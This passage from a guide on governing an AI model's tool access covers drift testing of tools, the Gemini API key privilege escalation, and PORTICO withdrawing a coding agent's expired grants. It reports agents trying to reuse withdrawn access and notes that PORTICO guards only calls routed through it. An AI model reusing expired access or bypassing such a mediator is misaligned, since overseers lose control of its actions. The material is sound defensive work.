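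A hash of a tool's definition won't reveal a change in the tool's behaviour. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a tool's responses to a set of test calls when the tool is approved. A program later repeats a random selection of those calls and compares the responses, ignoring fields such as timestamps. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools responded differently although their version numbers hadn't changed.

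This method also misses some changes, including side effects that leave the response unchanged, such as the PDF upload. In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, two altered tools always passed because none of the recorded calls reached the part that had changed. For tools that write or delete, the firm would also have to repeat the calls on spare records.

### Google API keys and Gemini

A credential can gain new powers without any change to the credential or the tool. For over a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps were not secret and could be put in a web page's public code. A key identified a project, the unit Google uses to group and bill for a customer's services.

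In February 2026, Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, showed that this was no longer true. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that the same keys could give access to Gemini, Google's AI service. If anyone enabled Gemini in a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys gained access to it without a warning, and new keys were unrestricted by default. A stranger could then copy a key from a web page, read files that the firm that owned the key had uploaded to Gemini, and run up charges.

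Leon found 2,863 such keys in an archive of public web pages. One came from the website of a Google product and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The count doesn't show how many of the projects held private files. Some developers did incur charges. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) cites one who reported an $82,000 bill within 48 hours.

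Google first told Truffle Security that the behaviour was intended. A week later, after seeing examples from its own websites, it reclassified the report as a bug. On 19 June 2026, Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini. It also announced that from September it would reject all old-type keys. The replacement keys belong to a program's own account and work only with Gemini by default. Google now says developers should treat a Gemini key "like a password".

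An inventory could easily have missed this. The entry "Maps key: identifies the project, not secret" was correct when somebody wrote it, and no tool definition changed afterwards. But someone, perhaps a colleague trying out a prototype, changed the project's list of enabled services. A firm can catch such changes by regularly testing what a credential should *not* be able to do. In this case, a program would try the Maps key on every other service in the project and raise an alarm if one accepted it.

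### Authority that outlasts its task

Access can also be right when the firm grants it and wrong an hour later. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, a program that stands between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws temporary access once the reason for it has ended. In the main example, an agent has to add a setting to one file and carry the change over into a second:

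1. A written contract lists the files that the agent may use from the start, those it may request later, the events that end each grant, and anything always forbidden.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that is valid only for that task, file, operation and period.
3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's options.
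5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything changes.

Only events from a trusted source, such as the test result or a person's decision, can end or extend a grant. The agent can't do either by declaring that it has finished.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reread a file after its grant had ended, and all six attempts to write. The other version allowed all sixteen. These differences follow almost directly from the design, so they confirm that withdrawal works but don't measure how often agents misuse old access. Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks that a result is reproducible, so the formula for independent tests doesn't apply to them.

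The agent completed fewer runs with PORTICO. On tasks that mostly needed temporary access, it completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. On real software projects, it completed 31 of 42 with PORTICO and all 42 when grants never ended. Some grants ended too early, and the contract had no way to renew them.

For Northwind's address, the firm could end the assistant's `contact.edit` grant when a new read of the database shows the new address. It should also set an expiry time in case that never happens. PORTICO's guarantee covers only calls that pass through it, so when the firm tests whether access has been withdrawn, it should also try to use the old access without going through PORTICO.

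### When to repeat the inventory, and who should own it

Some events should trigger a new check straight away:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A tool definition's hash or a server's host changes | that server's lines in the inventory, before restoring write access |
| Someone updates or reinstalls a server | the recorded test calls |
| Someone enables a service or creates a credential | what every credential in that project or account can now reach |
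| A provider changes its rules on permissions, sharing or deletion | the affected lines, and any grant that relies on them |
| The firm changes the assistant's model or adds an agent | the whole test plan |
| The firm reorganises its teams or buys another company | account links, role mappings and the meaning of "assigned" |
| An incident, or a refusal that nobody can explain | every tool that the request passed through |

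The firm also needs to check everything regularly, because some changes trigger none of these. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the public MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of short descriptions changed within 30 days. If a firm's 12 servers changed independently at the average rate for entries, the chance of at least one changed entry in a month would be 1 − 0.881¹², or about 78%. A monthly check therefore seems reasonable for tools that can change or delete things, and read-only tools can probably wait longer.

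Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that have changed most in the past works badly. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because most of those servers had never changed before. Bharti recommends a check whenever a description's hash changes, plus periodic checks of the full list.

The administrator of each tool should own that tool's lines, since they hear about changes first. But an administrator who sees only the customer database can't notice that "delete" now means something different there than on the cloud host. One named person has to own the policy's terms across all the tools, with the power to suspend the assistant's write access without waiting for a meeting. In this firm, that could be whoever answers for the policy. Someone other than the engineer who connected a tool should run its tests, because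 that engineer would probably repeat any misreading of the tool when writing them. If nobody has rechecked a line by its due date, the assistant should lose write access to that tool until somebody does, so that the safeguard still works after the owner has left the firm.
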